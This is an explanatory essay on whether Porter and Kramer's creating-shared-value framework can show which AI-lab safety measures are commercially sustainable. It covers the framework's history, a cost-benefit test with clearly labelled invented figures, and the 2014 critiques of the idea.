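# Can the creating-shared-value framework tell AI labs which safety measures are commercially sustainable?

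## What is creating shared value, and why apply it to AI safety?

Creating shared value is an approach to business strategy based on the claim that a company can gain an edge over its rivals by solving social problems. Michael Porter, a Harvard professor and pioneer in the study of corporate strategy, and Mark Kramer, a consultant, developed it in three articles for the *Harvard Business Review* between 2002 and 2011. Their examples came from businesses such as coffee, retailing and mobile banking, but the claim is also relevant to the companies that build the most advanced AI, which spend money and time making their models safer. Some of that spending may pay for itself, in which case a profit-seeking company will keep it up. The rest depends on conscience, law, or the patience of shareholders.

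### From charity to strategy

The history of creating shared value starts with *A Friedman doctrine*, in which the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that an executive works for the company's owners. In his view, an executive who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing the owners and deciding, without a vote, how to spend the tax.

Porter and Kramer (2002), in *The Competitive Advantage of Corporate Philanthropy*, conceded Friedman's point for most of the corporate giving they saw, which was made up of many small donations that often reflected the personal tastes of executives and staff. But they identified two assumptions in his argument: that whatever a company spends on society comes out of its economic results, and that a company's dollar does no more good than a private donor's. Both assumptions fail, they argued, when a company gives to improve its "competitive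 context", the business conditions where it operates. These include how well trained the workers are, how demanding the customers are, how fair the rules are, and how capable the nearby suppliers are.

Their main example was Cisco, which makes equipment that connects computers to the internet. In the late 1990s its customers could not find enough people to run their networks, and the shortage was holding back Cisco's growth. Cisco's engineers developed a course for schools and colleges. Five years after it began, the programme ran in 9,900 academies and had produced more than 115,000 graduates. Cisco put the cost at $150 million.

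Those graduates could just as well install a competitor's routers. Porter and Kramer saw this problem and gave five reasons why the donor still comes out ahead. Some rivals operate elsewhere and miss the benefit. Companies can share the cost. The market leader gains the most from any growth in the market. A well-chosen project suits the donor's strategy better than anyone else's. The company that starts the project gets the reputation and the relationships. Each reason holds only in some industries, and a small company with many rivals nearby could count on few of them.

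Grand Circle Travel, which sells tours to older Americans, illustrates the difference between a shared gain and a competitive advantage, which is an edge over rivals in cost or in what customers will pay. The company gave more than $12 million to preserve historic sites, among them the ruins of Ephesus in Turkey. Other operators take their customers to the same places, so the preservation work alone gave Grand Circle no advantage. Its advantage came from close ties with the organisations that look after the sites, which let it offer its travellers special visits.

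### The Nestlé connection

The phrase "creating shared value" took shape during a job for Nestlé, the Swiss food company, which hired Kramer's consulting firm, FSG, to study its social impact in Latin America and recommend improvements. Nestlé's report on the region (2006) opens with Kramer interviewing the company's chief executive, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, about the concept. The journalist Ken Stier, in *Nestlé* (2006), wrote that FSG's consultants had devised the model while studying the company. Brabeck gave his shareholders a slightly different account, saying that the two academics already held the theory and had confirmed it at Nestlé.

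Outside experts were skeptical at first. James Post of Boston University, who had spent nine years on a commission auditing Nestlé's marketing of infant formula, told Stier that the initiative was "interesting, and suggestive, but not convincing". He thought the harder question was how a company would divide the gains with everyone who had helped produce them.

At the end of that year, *Strategy and Society* (Porter and Kramer, 2006) introduced the idea to a general business audience, along with a way to sort social issues by how closely they bear on a company's business. Nestlé was again the main example. In 1962 the company wanted to sell milk products in India and got permission to build a dairy in Moga, a poor northern district where 60 percent of calves died as newborns and farmers could not keep milk cold. Nestlé built refrigerated collection points, sent veterinarians and agronomists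 out with the milk trucks, and helped farmers pay for deep wells. The number of local suppliers grew from 180 to more than 75,000, calf deaths fell by three quarters, and milk output rose fiftyfold.

Nestlé was FSG's client, so the glowing tone warrants some caution. But Nestlé went to Moga for milk and was still buying it there more than forty years later, which would be hard to fake.

### The definition and the three routes

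In *Creating Shared Value*, written after the financial crisis, Porter and Kramer (2011) described capitalism as under siege and proposed shared value as the new purpose of the corporation. The article won that year's McKinsey Award, and FSG, on its *Creating Shared Value* page, credits it with sparking a global movement. Porter took the idea to Davos and to the World Bank, though a post on the World Bank's blog, *Creating 'Shared Value'*, noted that it resembled an argument Ian Davis of the consultancy McKinsey had made in 2005.

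Porter and Kramer define shared value as "policies and operating practices that enhance the competitiveness of a company" and that also improve economic and social conditions in the communities around it. They define value as benefits relative to costs, so a company that reports only how much it spent, or how many people it helped, has not yet shown that it created value. The article gives a figure for the return on spending in only a few cases. One is Johnson & Johnson's health programmes for its own staff, which saved the company $250 million in health-care costs, or $2.71 for every dollar it spent on wellness from 2002 to 2008.

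Creating shared value means increasing the total value produced, not redistributing what already exists. Fair trade redistributes money by paying poor farmers more for the same crop. Porter and Kramer would rather help farmers grow more and better crops. They cite early studies of cocoa farmers in Côte d'Ivoire suggesting that fair trade could raise incomes by 10 to 20 percent, while investment in growing methods and local suppliers could raise them by more than 300 percent.

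The creating-shared-value framework includes three routes to shared value. One is to rethink products and markets by asking which social needs a company could serve at a profit. For example, Vodafone's M-PESA let people in Kenya bank by mobile phone. It signed up 10 million customers in three years and came to handle money equal to 11 percent of the country's GDP.

A company can also create shared value by changing its value chain, Porter's term for everything a business does from buying materials to looking after the customer. Social harm there often shows up as waste. In 2009 Wal-Mart reduced its packaging and replanned its truck routes, which cut 100 million miles from its deliveries and saved $200 million even as it shipped more goods.

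The last route is to build up the local cluster, meaning the suppliers, service firms, schools and other institutions that a company depends on in a given place. Nespresso, Nestlé's capsule coffee business, needed a steady supply of unusual coffees from small farmers who were stuck with low yields and poor quality. Nestlé gave them advice, guaranteed their bank loans and helped them get plants and fertiliser. It measured quality at the point of purchase so it could pay growers directly for better beans. It also worked to develop local farming, technical, financial and transport firms, and helped co-operatives finance shared mills. As a result, the farmers earned more and Nestlé got the steady supply of coffee it needed.

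The evidence in "Creating Shared Value" is thin by the paper's own standard. The paper reports M-PESA's customer numbers and the money moved, but not Vodafone's profit. It gives Wal-Mart's saving without the cost of achieving it. It reports higher incomes and a better supply for Nespresso, with no figures for either. These cases show how the mechanism could work but do not establish how often it does.

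All three routes rest on a claim about externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and so do not enter the company's accounts. Pollution is the textbook case, and the usual remedy is a tax or regulation that makes the polluter pay. Porter and Kramer argue that many supposed externalities also fall on the company, even where no law applies. Wal-Mart's surplus packaging, for example, harmed the environment and also cost Wal-Mart money. Because they claim this of many externalities, not all, someone still has to find out how much of any particular harm falls on the company that caused it, and how soon.

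### Charity, responsibility and Friedman

Porter and Kramer began with philanthropy, but by 2011 they instead wanted companies to do good through what they sell and how they make it.

Porter and Kramer also distinguished shared value from corporate social responsibility (CSR), the usual name for programmes that a company runs to be a good citizen. In their account, CSR is discretionary, companies undertake it in response to outside pressure, and its budget is fixed and separate from the main business. Shared value is supposed to be part of how the company makes its money. They had explained in 2006 why this difference matters in practice. Many companies justify CSR by its effect on their reputation, but the link between good deeds and customers' attitudes is too indirect to measure. A programme with no measurable return is easy to cut when new management arrives or the economy turns down.

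Creating shared value is closer to Friedman's view than it looks. Friedman accepted that a big employer in a small town might do well to spend money on local amenities or better local government, since that could attract good workers, hold down wages or reduce theft. He thought self-interest "entirely justified" such spending and objected only to calling it social responsibility. Porter and Kramer also call shared value self-interested behaviour and describe it as integral to maximising profit, so a measure that passes their test would usually pass his. Their disagreement with Friedman is mostly factual, about how many such opportunities exist. He mentioned them only in passing, while Porter and Kramer believe that every company has some and that most companies have overlooked them.

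They also set limits on the framework. They write that shared value presumes a company already obeys the law, meets ethical standards and mitigates the harm its business causes, a presumption that critics have attacked. They accept that regulation has to stop companies from profiting by exploitation or deception, and that "not all societal problems can be solved through shared value solutions".

The presumption about harm makes the framework awkward to apply to AI. Most safety work at an AI company reduces harm from the company's own product. Asking whether that work is profitable means applying Porter and Kramer's test to something they took as given.

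### AI labs and what they do for safety

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A safety measure is anything on which a lab spends money, computing power or time in order to reduce harm from its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) catalogues dozens of them. In plain words, the main kinds are these:

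- Labs filter the data from which a model learns, for instance to keep out knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.
- They train the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- They test it before release, with standard sets of problems and with "red teams", people who play the attacker and look for ways to make the model misbehave.
- They run filters on what users type and what the model answers, and monitor how people use it.
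- They control access, by vetting customers, closing the accounts of criminals and releasing a new model to a small group first.
- They protect the model itself against theft.
- They do research on how models work inside, which remains poorly understood.
- They publish test results, report incidents and invite outsiders to report flaws, sometimes for a reward.
- They promise to hold back. Under the safety framework that Meta published, for example, the company would not release a model it rated as high risk, and would stop developing one it rated as critical.

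These measures place very different demands on a lab. A filter uses some computing power on every request, and a red team needs skilled people. Holding a model back for more tests can lose a lab customers to a less careful competitor that gets to market first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this trade-off between speed and safety as an industry-wide problem. The measures also benefit different people. A paying customer who gets wrong answers can complain or leave, but when someone uses a model to make fake sexual images of a real person, the victim bears the harm and may have no dealings with the lab. According to the report, companies are likely to underinvest where harm is spread thin, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

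The useful question is therefore which safety measures are commercially sustainable, rather than whether safety as a whole is profitable. A measure is commercially sustainable if a profit-seeking lab would keep it up year after year because it earns or saves more than it costs, including the cost of any delay. Xie, Eslami and Zimmerman (2026) argue in *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* that industry has adopted little of the research on responsible AI because researchers often ignore a company's need to create value. They urge designers to generate many options and look for those that are ethically better and also meet business goals. Because theirs is a position paper, it does not report how many such options designers would find.

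A lab's managers would want the answer so they know which measures will survive a bad year without special protection and which will need a rule, a separate budget or a chief executive determined to keep them. Investors have a related concern because they see a safety budget as a single sum, though part of it may earn a return and the rest is a cost that management has chosen to bear. A lab's promise to keep paying is more believable for the part that may earn a return.

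Regulators have the most to gain, since a rule that orders companies to do what they would do anyway wastes effort. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety incentives in a market where one company supplies an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it collects only part of the gain from its safety work. If real markets behave like this one, regulators mainly need to address underinvestment by the labs.

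## How would the framework test a safety measure?

Porter and Kramer's work contains most of a test for safety measures, though the parts are spread across different articles and none of them mentions AI. The first part is a rule for choosing projects. Porter and Kramer wrote in 2006 that a company should ask "not whether a cause is worthy but whether it presents an opportunity" to benefit society and the business together.

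### Three kinds of social issue

A company finds such opportunities by sorting social issues into three kinds. Generic issues matter to society, but the company has little effect on them and they have little effect on its ability to compete. Value-chain impacts are the good and bad effects of the company's everyday work. Issues of competitive context are outside conditions that strongly affect the company's ability to compete where it operates.

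The same issue can fall into different categories for different companies. In Porter and Kramer's example, AIDS in Africa may be a generic issue for Home Depot, an American retailer. It is a value-chain impact for the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline and part of the competitive context for Anglo American, a mining company that depends on African workers. Managers should therefore sort the issues separately for each business unit and main location, then rank them by potential impact.

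The sorting carries over to AI without much trouble. Take a lab that sells a chatbot and access to the model behind it:

- **Generic issue:** crashes of driverless cars that run another company's software. This is a serious AI safety problem, but the lab neither causes it nor loses much by it. If the lab's parent company ran driverless taxis, the answer would change.
- **Value-chain impact:** fraud that criminals commit with the lab's own model.
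- **Competitive context:** a shortage of independent testers whom hospitals and banks trust. Buyers who cannot tell whether a model is reliable may put off buying one.

Most of a lab's safety work concerns value-chain impacts, because it reduces harm from the lab's own product. Porter and Kramer thought companies should eliminate as many of these harms as possible, mostly by adopting what works elsewhere. They called this "responsive" and reserved "strategic" for a few projects with large and distinctive benefits for both the company and society. A company can sometimes turn harm reduction into strategy, as Volvo did when it made safety central to the appeal of its cars. A lab therefore can't use this sorting to determine whether a fraud filter is profitable, but it can use it to avoid causes where it has little to contribute and little to gain.

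### Closeness, cost and copying

The 2011 article adds the condition that a project should be close to the company's main business. Porter and Kramer argued that a company gains the most from such projects, and so can keep up its commitment to them, and that it also has the most resources to bring to them. A grant for research on driverless cars would not meet this condition for an AI lab, but training a model to make fewer errors meets it well, since it improves the product customers pay for and uses staff and computers the lab already has.

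A second condition is that the test must compare a safety measure's benefits with its costs, because the framework defines value as benefits relative to costs. The number of safety researchers a lab employs, or the hours its red teams work, measures only cost.

On copying, the article claims that competitive advantages from shared value "will often be more sustainable than conventional cost and quality improvements". Porter and Kramer gave little argument for this, and five years earlier they had been more cautious about harm reduction. They wrote then that a company that handles its harms better than others will gain an edge, but that "any advantage is likely to be temporary". Since most safety work is harm reduction, a lab would be wise to plan for any advantage from it to be temporary.

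Porter (1996) explains in *What is Strategy?* why such advantages fade. A company can outperform its rivals only if it establishes a difference it can preserve, but good methods spread quickly, and those that work in the most settings spread fastest. For example, America's big commercial printing companies all bought the same new presses, ran them faster and cut their crews. Productivity rose, but the gains went to customers and equipment suppliers. The profit margin of R.R. Donnelley, the industry leader, was above 7 percent throughout the 1980s but had fallen below 4.6 percent by 1995.

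In Porter's account, a trade-off protects what makes a company different, because a rival has to give something up to copy it. Southwest Airlines kept its fares low by doing without meals, assigned seats and baggage transfers. Continental tried to match it on some routes while running a full-service airline on the rest, and ended up with late planes, a thousand complaints a day and losses of hundreds of millions of dollars.

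By this reasoning, a training method that reduces errors in any model would give a lab only a short lead. A lab might keep its lead longer if it built its whole business around cautious customers such as hospitals and turned away customers who wanted fewer restrictions. A rival that wanted both groups would have to serve each without putting off the other.

### Four steps for checking the results

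*Measuring Shared Value* (Porter, Hills and colleagues, 2012) sets out a procedure for testing whether a project works. Here is how it would apply to a fraud filter.

1. **Identify the issue.** The lab looks through the harms linked to its product for ones where an improvement could raise revenue or lower costs, and picks fraud.
2. **Make the business case.** It sets targets, estimates the filter's cost, and models how much fraud the filter would prevent and how much money it would bring in or save. Then it decides whether to go ahead.
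3. **Track progress.** It compares spending, blocked requests and financial results with the forecast.
4. **Measure the results.** It checks whether less fraud really did lead to the expected savings, and uses the answer to improve the filter or drop it.

The last step matters most, because a project can do good and a company can make money without either causing the other. Coca-Cola checked for a link between the two in its training programme for poor young people in Brazil. The company taught them retailing and placed them with local shops, expecting that better-run shops would sell more Coca-Cola. It tracked job placements, the trainees' self-esteem, its own sales and people's attachment to the brand. About 30 percent of trainees went straight into a first job with Coca-Cola or a partner, and a training site became profitable within two years. The company also learned from the data that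 low self-esteem was keeping trainees out of work, so it changed the course.

These results had no comparison group, so some of the trainees might have found work anyway. Porter and colleagues considered randomised trials too slow and expensive for this purpose. Several companies whose programmes they praised, including Nestlé and Intel, also supported the research. The cases are better evidence that companies can follow the procedure than that the returns are typical.

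InterContinental Hotels offers a closer model for an AI lab. It tested dozens of ways to save energy and water and reduce waste in pilot hotels, then ranked them by environmental effect and financial return. Solar power was popular with the public but did worse than less glamorous options on both counts. A lab could rank its safety measures in the same way, but their benefits would be harder to measure. Energy savings show up on a bill, while a safety measure often works by preventing a bad event. Porter and colleagues noted, in discussing legal compliance, that companies rarely try to quantify what they gain by avoiding such events.

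### The test as a formula

The following formula is a reconstruction. Porter and Kramer never wrote one, and part of it goes further than they were willing to go. It uses four quantities, all in money, over the same period, and compared with what would have happened without the measure:

- *c* is the cost of the measure in staff, computing power and so on.
- *d* is the profit that the lab loses if the measure delays a product.
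- *r* is the retained benefit, the part that reaches the lab. It consists of savings and added revenue, minus the cost of serving any extra customers.
- *s* is the benefit to everyone else, minus any losses they suffer. "Everyone else" includes customers, rivals and people who have never used the product.

The measure pays if

*r* > *c* + *d*.

It is worth doing for society if

*r* + *s* > *c* + *d*.

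The two conditions differ only by *s*. If *s* is large, a measure can lose money for the lab and still do more good than it costs. A lab that follows only the first condition will reject that measure, even though its managers have judged their own interests correctly.

*s* includes rivals because their gains can offset a lab's losses. If a lab holds back a model and some of its customers buy from a competitor instead, the lab loses their business, but the customers still have a product and the competitor earns the profit. For society, most of that money has moved from one company to another rather than been lost.

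In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) call the underlying effect "business stealing", which occurs when a firm enters a market and reduces the sales of the firms already there. The newcomer counts all its profit as a gain, but calculating the gain to society requires subtracting the value of what the other firms no longer produce. In one of their examples, seven firms enter when three would be best for society.

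A delay has this effect in reverse. The lab counts all of its lost profit, while society should add back what rivals gain. Society should still count some loss, however, because Mankiw and Whinston also showed that customers benefit from variety in ways that sellers don't capture as profit. People who have to settle for their second choice of model therefore lose something too.

The same correction applies when a safety measure attracts business. If a safer model wins customers from a rival, those customers' payments are part of *r*, and the rival's lost profit is subtracted from *s*.

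### What is left after rivals copy

The first condition says whether a measure pays today. To see whether it will last, let *r′* be what remains of the retained benefit once rivals have adopted the measure too, and *d′* the cost of delay at that point. The durability condition is

*r′* > *c* + *d′*.

How much of *r* lasts depends on where it came from. Customers won from rivals may return to them once they offer the same thing, but customers who had avoided AI altogether and now trust it enough to buy may stay. Savings also last, unless competition forces the lab to pass them on in lower prices, as happened to the printers.

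A measure can fail this condition and still stay in place. Once buyers expect every model to have some protection, a lab that removed it would lose those buyers. The lab therefore keeps paying for the protection, although it earns no more than it did before any lab had it. Similarly, Donnelley could hardly have gone back to its old presses.

A safety measure can be profitable without giving a lab an edge over its rivals. If every lab saves $10 million by adopting the same $5 million monitoring system, they all profit but none gains an advantage over the others. Porter and Kramer promised competitive advantage, which is a more demanding standard than profitability. A measure should survive the next round of budget cuts if dropping it would cost the lab more than keeping it.

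### Three worked cases

All the numbers below are invented to show how the test works, and are not estimates of what real measures cost or earn. They are in millions of dollars a year, and the third case assumes one delayed release a year.

| Measure | *c* | *d* | *r* | *s* | Gain or loss for the lab | Gain or loss for society | For the lab, once rivals copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that cuts errors | 15 | 5 | 60 | 5 | +40 | +45 | +5 |
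| Filter against fraud | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 | −20 | +20 | −20 |
| Three-month delay for testing | 10 | 120 | 25 | 130 | −105 | +25 | −15 |

**Training that cuts errors** costs the lab 20. The lab saves 15 on complaints and refunds, earns 10 from people who are new to AI, and earns 35 from customers who leave its rivals. Customers and the people they serve gain 40 from better answers, but the rivals lose 35, so *s* is only 5. When the rivals adopt the same training, the lab no longer earns the 35. The remaining 25 still covers the cost, so the measure stays profitable after it stops giving the lab an advantage.

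A filter against fraud costs the lab 30 because it has to check every request. The lab recovers 10 because its staff spend less time investigating abuse. If every fraudster it stopped gave up, victims would be better off by 80, but half of them switch to another lab's model, so *s* is 40. The filter is worth having, but the lab loses 20 by running it.

If the other labs install filters too, victims benefit because the fraudsters have fewer places to go, and *s* rises towards 80. The first lab still saves only 10. Judging the filter by one lab's results alone would therefore understate what it could do as a standard practice.

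**A three-month delay for testing** costs the lab 10 for the tests and 120 in lost profit, of which 90 goes to rivals. The lab recovers 25 because fixing flaws is cheaper before release than after. Customers lose 20 by waiting or making do with another model, while the public avoids harm worth 60. Adding the rivals' 90 to the public's 60 and subtracting the customers' 20 gives an *s* of 130.

The delay is very bad for the lab but modestly good for society. Society's gain of 25 depends on excluding the 90 from its costs. Someone who counted all the lab's lost profit as a cost to society would find a loss of 65 and advise against the delay. The gain also assumes that the rival's model does no extra harm. If customers use a less safe model during those three months and the extra harm exceeds 25, the delay leaves society worse off.

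If every lab delayed, customers would have nowhere else to go, and *d* might fall from 120 to 30. The lab's loss would shrink from 105 to 15. The example shows that *d* depends heavily on what the other labs do, though not how large it is when labs are really racing.

### How much, over what period and for whom?

In the third case, the $60 million of prevented harm could represent many small injuries or a tail risk, meaning a rare event with very large losses. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $60 billion disaster has an expected cost of $60 million. If the true chance is one in ten thousand, the expected cost falls to $6 million and the delay is no longer worthwhile. The framework doesn't help a lab choose between those two probabilities.

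Porter and his co-authors would object to putting a money value on *s*. They rejected methods that price social outcomes, partly because those methods sometimes have to put a price on a human life. They also wrote that different kinds of outcome, such as health and education, cannot be added together. They preferred to track each social result in its own units alongside the company's actual earnings. That is enough for a manager checking whether a project is profitable, since *r*, *c* and *d* are all the company's own money. It is much less helpful to someone deciding whether an unprofitable measure is worth requiring, or weighing the fraud a filter prevents against the harmless medical questions it blocks. Porter and Kramer themselves wrote in 2006 that the "moral calculus" for weighing one social benefit against another did not yet exist.

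Later research has not settled how to measure shared value. *How to Measure Shared Value*, which questioned academics and business people in two rounds, notes that there is still no suitable scale and proposes four dimensions: social, environmental, economic and innovation value. Przygocka (2025) finds that social value is still barely defined, if at all.

A lab could measure part of *s* with a method drug companies use. Porter and colleagues point out that these companies test a medicine on a sample of patients and use the result to estimate its effect on everyone else. A lab could similarly run its filter on a sample of requests and estimate how many harmful answers the filter stops. The lab would still have to find out how many of those answers would have led to a crime.

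The choice of period can also reverse the verdict. Error training earns the lab 40 in the first year and 5 a year after rivals copy it, so a method that cost 45 to develop would show a loss after one year and a profit after three. Porter and Kramer recommended treating shared value as a long-term investment, like research and development, but they did not say how long a company should wait for a return. In their own example of asbestos, evidence of the danger built up for more than 50 years before any company was held liable, and many of the companies then went bankrupt. For most of that time, a manager who looked ten years ahead would have found no financial reason to give up asbestos.

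The people who count under the 2011 definition are those in the communities where a company operates. That works well enough for a dairy in Moga, where Nestlé could visit the farmers and count their calves. But an AI lab may have customers in most countries, and the victims of a fraud committed with its model may live where it has no office and no sales. If they fall outside the lab's "communities", *s* for the fraud filter drops to almost nothing, and the framework would treat a measure worth 20 to society as a waste of money.

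## What do the framework's critics say, and what is the reply?

The main debate over creating shared value took place in the *California Management Review* in 2014. Crane, Palazzo and colleagues (2014) argued in *Contesting the Value of "Creating Shared Value"* that the idea is unoriginal, ignores the tensions between social and economic goals, is naive about whether companies follow the rules, and rests on a shallow view of the corporation. Porter and Kramer replied briefly, and the four critics, all professors of business ethics or corporate responsibility, answered in the same issue.

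The critics were in a small minority by their own count. Of the 250 works they checked that had cited Porter and Kramer's 2011 article, 89 percent were broadly positive about it and 2 percent were negative. The critics also credited the idea with getting executives' attention and making social problems a matter of strategy by describing them as business opportunities.

Porter and Kramer promised to "reshape capitalism", and the critics judged them by that promise. Using their framework to sort safety measures by whether a lab would keep paying for them is much less ambitious, so an objection can refute the promise and still matter little for this use.

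### Is the idea new?

Crane and colleagues thought shared value looked new only because Porter and Kramer had caricatured CSR as a charity budget. Researchers had studied since the 1970s whether responsible behaviour raises profits, and a large literature on "strategic CSR" already recommended projects that support the main business. Ed Freeman, the best-known advocate of managing a company for everyone it affects, had long argued that this also creates value for shareholders. Rosabeth Moss Kanter had told readers of the *Harvard Business Review* 12 years earlier to treat community needs as a source of new ideas and markets. Stuart Hart, who had also written on the subject in that magazine, called shared value "intellectual piracy".

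Porter and Kramer replied that the magazine does not allow footnotes, that they credit other writers in their teaching, and that related ideas are not the same idea. Jed Emerson's "blended value", for example, seeks the largest sum of social, environmental and economic value, while shared value means solving social problems to make money. The critics pointed out that Porter and Kramer had not addressed strategic CSR, the most closely related idea.

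The origin of the name is also disputed. Besides the two accounts of how the idea arose at Nestlé, a former manager there gives a third in Trellis' *"Creating Shared Value" Is Lost in Translation*. The manager claims to have coined the phrase in 2005 as shorthand for a principle Nestlé had written down in 1998, and complains that Porter and Kramer's narrower definition steered companies towards individual projects.

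The charge of unoriginality matters little to a lab sorting its safety budget, since a test doesn't have to be new to work. It may even help the lab, because if shared value is strategic CSR under another name, then decades of studies on whether CSR is profitable are also evidence about shared value.

### Does it ignore the trade-offs?

Crane and colleagues' complaint about tensions is more serious. They argued that many business decisions have no win-win solution, however creative the manager. A clothing brand that paid its suppliers enough for a living wage might use up much of its profit before the money reached workers in the cotton fields. Activists fighting slave labour on cocoa farms will treat any compromise as a betrayal.

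The critics' main example was microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people. Porter and Kramer had cited it approvingly as an idea invented for developing countries that was now spreading in the United States. The critics pointed to research by Epstein and Yuthas on lenders that aimed both to reduce poverty and to support themselves financially. A self-supporting lender can raise more capital and serve more clients, but trying to become self-supporting tends to shift its attention from its clients to its funders and finances. Epstein and Yuthas called this shift "drift". The industry gained clients and money but made only limited progress against poverty.

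Drift could damage the sorting test too, if a lab used the test to set budgets. Suppose a safety team had to show every year that its work brought in more than it cost. The team would have an incentive to spend more time on errors that annoy customers and less on misuse that hurts strangers. Its results would look better each year even as the public became less safe, without anyone deciding to abandon the work on misuse.

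Except for the point about drift, this charge weakens Porter and Kramer's optimism more than it weakens the framework as a way to sort safety measures. In the invented fraud filter example, the lab loses 20 and society gains 20, so the trade-off is visible. The problem arises when a company celebrates only the projects that pass and forgets the rest.

The critics had some reason to expect that companies would see shared value projects as making up for harm elsewhere. King and Pucker (2021), in *The Dangerous Allure of Win-Win Strategies*, tell a story from Guido Palazzo, who wrote the 2014 critique with three others. Palazzo had criticised an international food and drink company over slave labour in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, and its executives invited him to visit a shared value project. They seemed to him to believe that the project made up for what the company did elsewhere. He told them,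 "Fix your core problems first." This is one man's account of an unnamed company, but it matches what he and his co-authors had warned about.

King and Pucker also doubt that many easy wins exist. If a social project reliably made money, competitors should already have found it, so anyone who claims such projects are common has to explain why managers and competitors missed them. By the same reasoning, AI labs probably already run most of the profitable safety measures. Sorting measures by profitability would then teach a lab's managers little, but a regulator could still use the results, because the measures labs hadn't adopted would mostly be unprofitable. The argument is weaker for a young industry whose products change every few months, since managers have had less time to look.

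Kramer replied to King and Pucker that win-win strategies "only work when there is a direct causal relationship" between the social benefit and the company's economics. His reply appears in du Plessis (2021), *Business Models for a Better World*, a post written for a group that promotes shared value. He added that many companies run social projects that do nothing for their competitiveness, and that many others have harmful products or business models with "no easy win-win solutions". In *Where ESG Fails* (2019), Kramer, Porter and their colleague George Serafeim had already conceded that the evidence that shared value raises shareholder returns was "still limited and company-specific".

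Kramer did not give up the larger claim. His slides for a debate later in 2021, *Are corporate 'win-win' strategies an effective way of alleviating social & environmental problems?*, still described the success of companies and of society as "inextricably linked". But the sorting test requires only his answer to King and Pucker. The test works only if some measures pass and others fail, and if someone can trace how a given measure brings money back to the lab.

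### What does it take for granted?

Porter and Kramer's 2011 article states its presumption about law, ethics and harm in one sentence. Crane and colleagues found this remarkable in a plan to restore trust in business. Multinational companies often work in countries whose governments can't or won't enforce the rules, and suppliers cheat on inspections. A company that takes compliance as given can pick the easy projects and leave the worst problems alone. In a 2014 blog post, *Four Big Problems with "Creating Shared Value"*, Crane and Matten compared the sentence to a similar condition in Friedman's essay, and in a reply to a reader below the post they called both "get-out clauses".

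Porter and Kramer replied that the critics had misread them. They said they had meant that legal compliance and "a narrow sense of social responsibility" are prerequisites for shared value, which goes much further, and had never claimed that companies always obey the law.

Porter and Kramer also defended their reliance on self-interest. They said that writers who told companies to put the greater good before profit had been talking to "deaf corporate ears", while shared value had changed what companies do because it "aligns social progress with corporate self-interest". The critics doubted that anyone could prove this, since only the label distinguishes a shared value project from strategic CSR.

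In their rejoinder, the critics focused mainly on the word "prerequisites". A company has to meet a prerequisite before it moves on, and they asked which company could honestly say it had settled all its ethical dilemmas. They argued that Porter and Kramer "are hiding all the tough challenges" in the prerequisites. Chevron and Novartis both supported the Shared Value Initiative, an organisation that promotes the idea, but the reputational problems that mattered to them came from court rulings in 2013, over pollution in Ecuador for Chevron and drug patents in India for Novartis.

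Schramm (2017) later agreed with the critics, calling the presumption a refusal to face the real problems. The critics have the stronger argument on this point, and the consequences for AI are large.

### If preventing a catastrophe is a prerequisite

Porter and Kramer's prerequisites for creating shared value include mitigating "any harm caused by the business". This could cover a filter that stops a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. If a lab's model supplied knowledge the attacker could not have got elsewhere, few people would accept the argument that the attacker, not the business, caused the harm.

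The filter is then a prerequisite, and the lab has to run it whether or not it pays. The same goes for testing a model for this danger, protecting it from theft, and delaying its release until both are done. All these measures would be in place before anyone applied the framework, so it would not be used to choose among them.

So a lab could not cite Porter and Kramer to justify dropping its bioweapon filter because the filter failed the profit test. In the invented example of the three-month delay, the lab loses 105. That loss doesn't justify skipping a delay meant to prevent a catastrophe, just as the cost of brakes doesn't justify selling a car without them.

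The 105 is still worth knowing because it is the amount the lab would gain by neglecting the duty. A profit-seeking lab is more likely to neglect a duty that costs it 105 than one that earns it 40, so the test can help predict which duties a lab will neglect, even where it shouldn't be used to decide what those duties are. Investors and regulators mostly need that prediction. A manager who uses the same numbers to choose which catastrophes to guard against has misunderstood the framework.

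The prerequisite reply also leaves open how much protection is enough. Porter and Kramer wrote "any harm", but a lab can't reduce the chance of misuse to zero without withdrawing its model, so it has to decide when to stop testing, perhaps after two weeks or three months. The profit test can't settle this, because a lab following it would stop once further testing was no longer profitable, and a prerequisite is supposed to hold whether it is profitable or not. The standard has to come from somewhere else, such as law, professional ethics or an agreement among labs.

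The reply also creates a problem for Porter and Kramer's own examples. Wal-Mart saved on packaging and fuel by reducing harm that it was causing itself. In a 2019 paper whose abstract appears in FH Wien's *NEW Publication in the Journal of Cleaner Production*, Gastón de los Reyes and Markus Scholz sort the known cases of shared value into "harm-reducing" and "giving-back". If reducing harm is a prerequisite for shared value, the harm-reducing cases no longer count, and if it isn't, the framework still faces the trade-offs that the critics complained about.

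Porter and Kramer could reply that companies must reduce harm to some minimum standard, and that any further reduction counts as shared value if it is profitable. TeachBHR's teaching note *Shared Value and Human Rights* describes a similar "two strand" approach, which separates harm reduction from shared value and could use human rights as part of the ethical standard.

On this reading, the framework still has a use at an AI lab. Training a model to make fewer everyday mistakes would mostly go beyond any likely minimum, so a lab could decide how much of it to do on commercial grounds. Protection against catastrophe would be part of the minimum. People would disagree about whether the fraud filter is too, and nothing in Porter and Kramer's work would settle that.

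### Is its view of the corporation too narrow?

Crane and colleagues objected that Porter and Kramer wanted to repair a whole economic system by changing individual companies, while leaving the companies' self-interest untouched. A company could run excellent local projects while lobbying aggressively for its own interests.

The critics also used Porter's earlier work against him. His best-known theory, the "five forces", explains an industry's profits by the rivalry among its companies, the threat of new companies and substitute products, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers. In that theory, suppliers and customers compete with the company for profit. Porter warned that "powerful suppliers capture more of the value for themselves" and wrote that the most successful companies expand an industry's profits in ways that give them an outsized share. A manager who followed this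 advice might hesitate to strengthen coffee farmers, who could then ask for higher prices.

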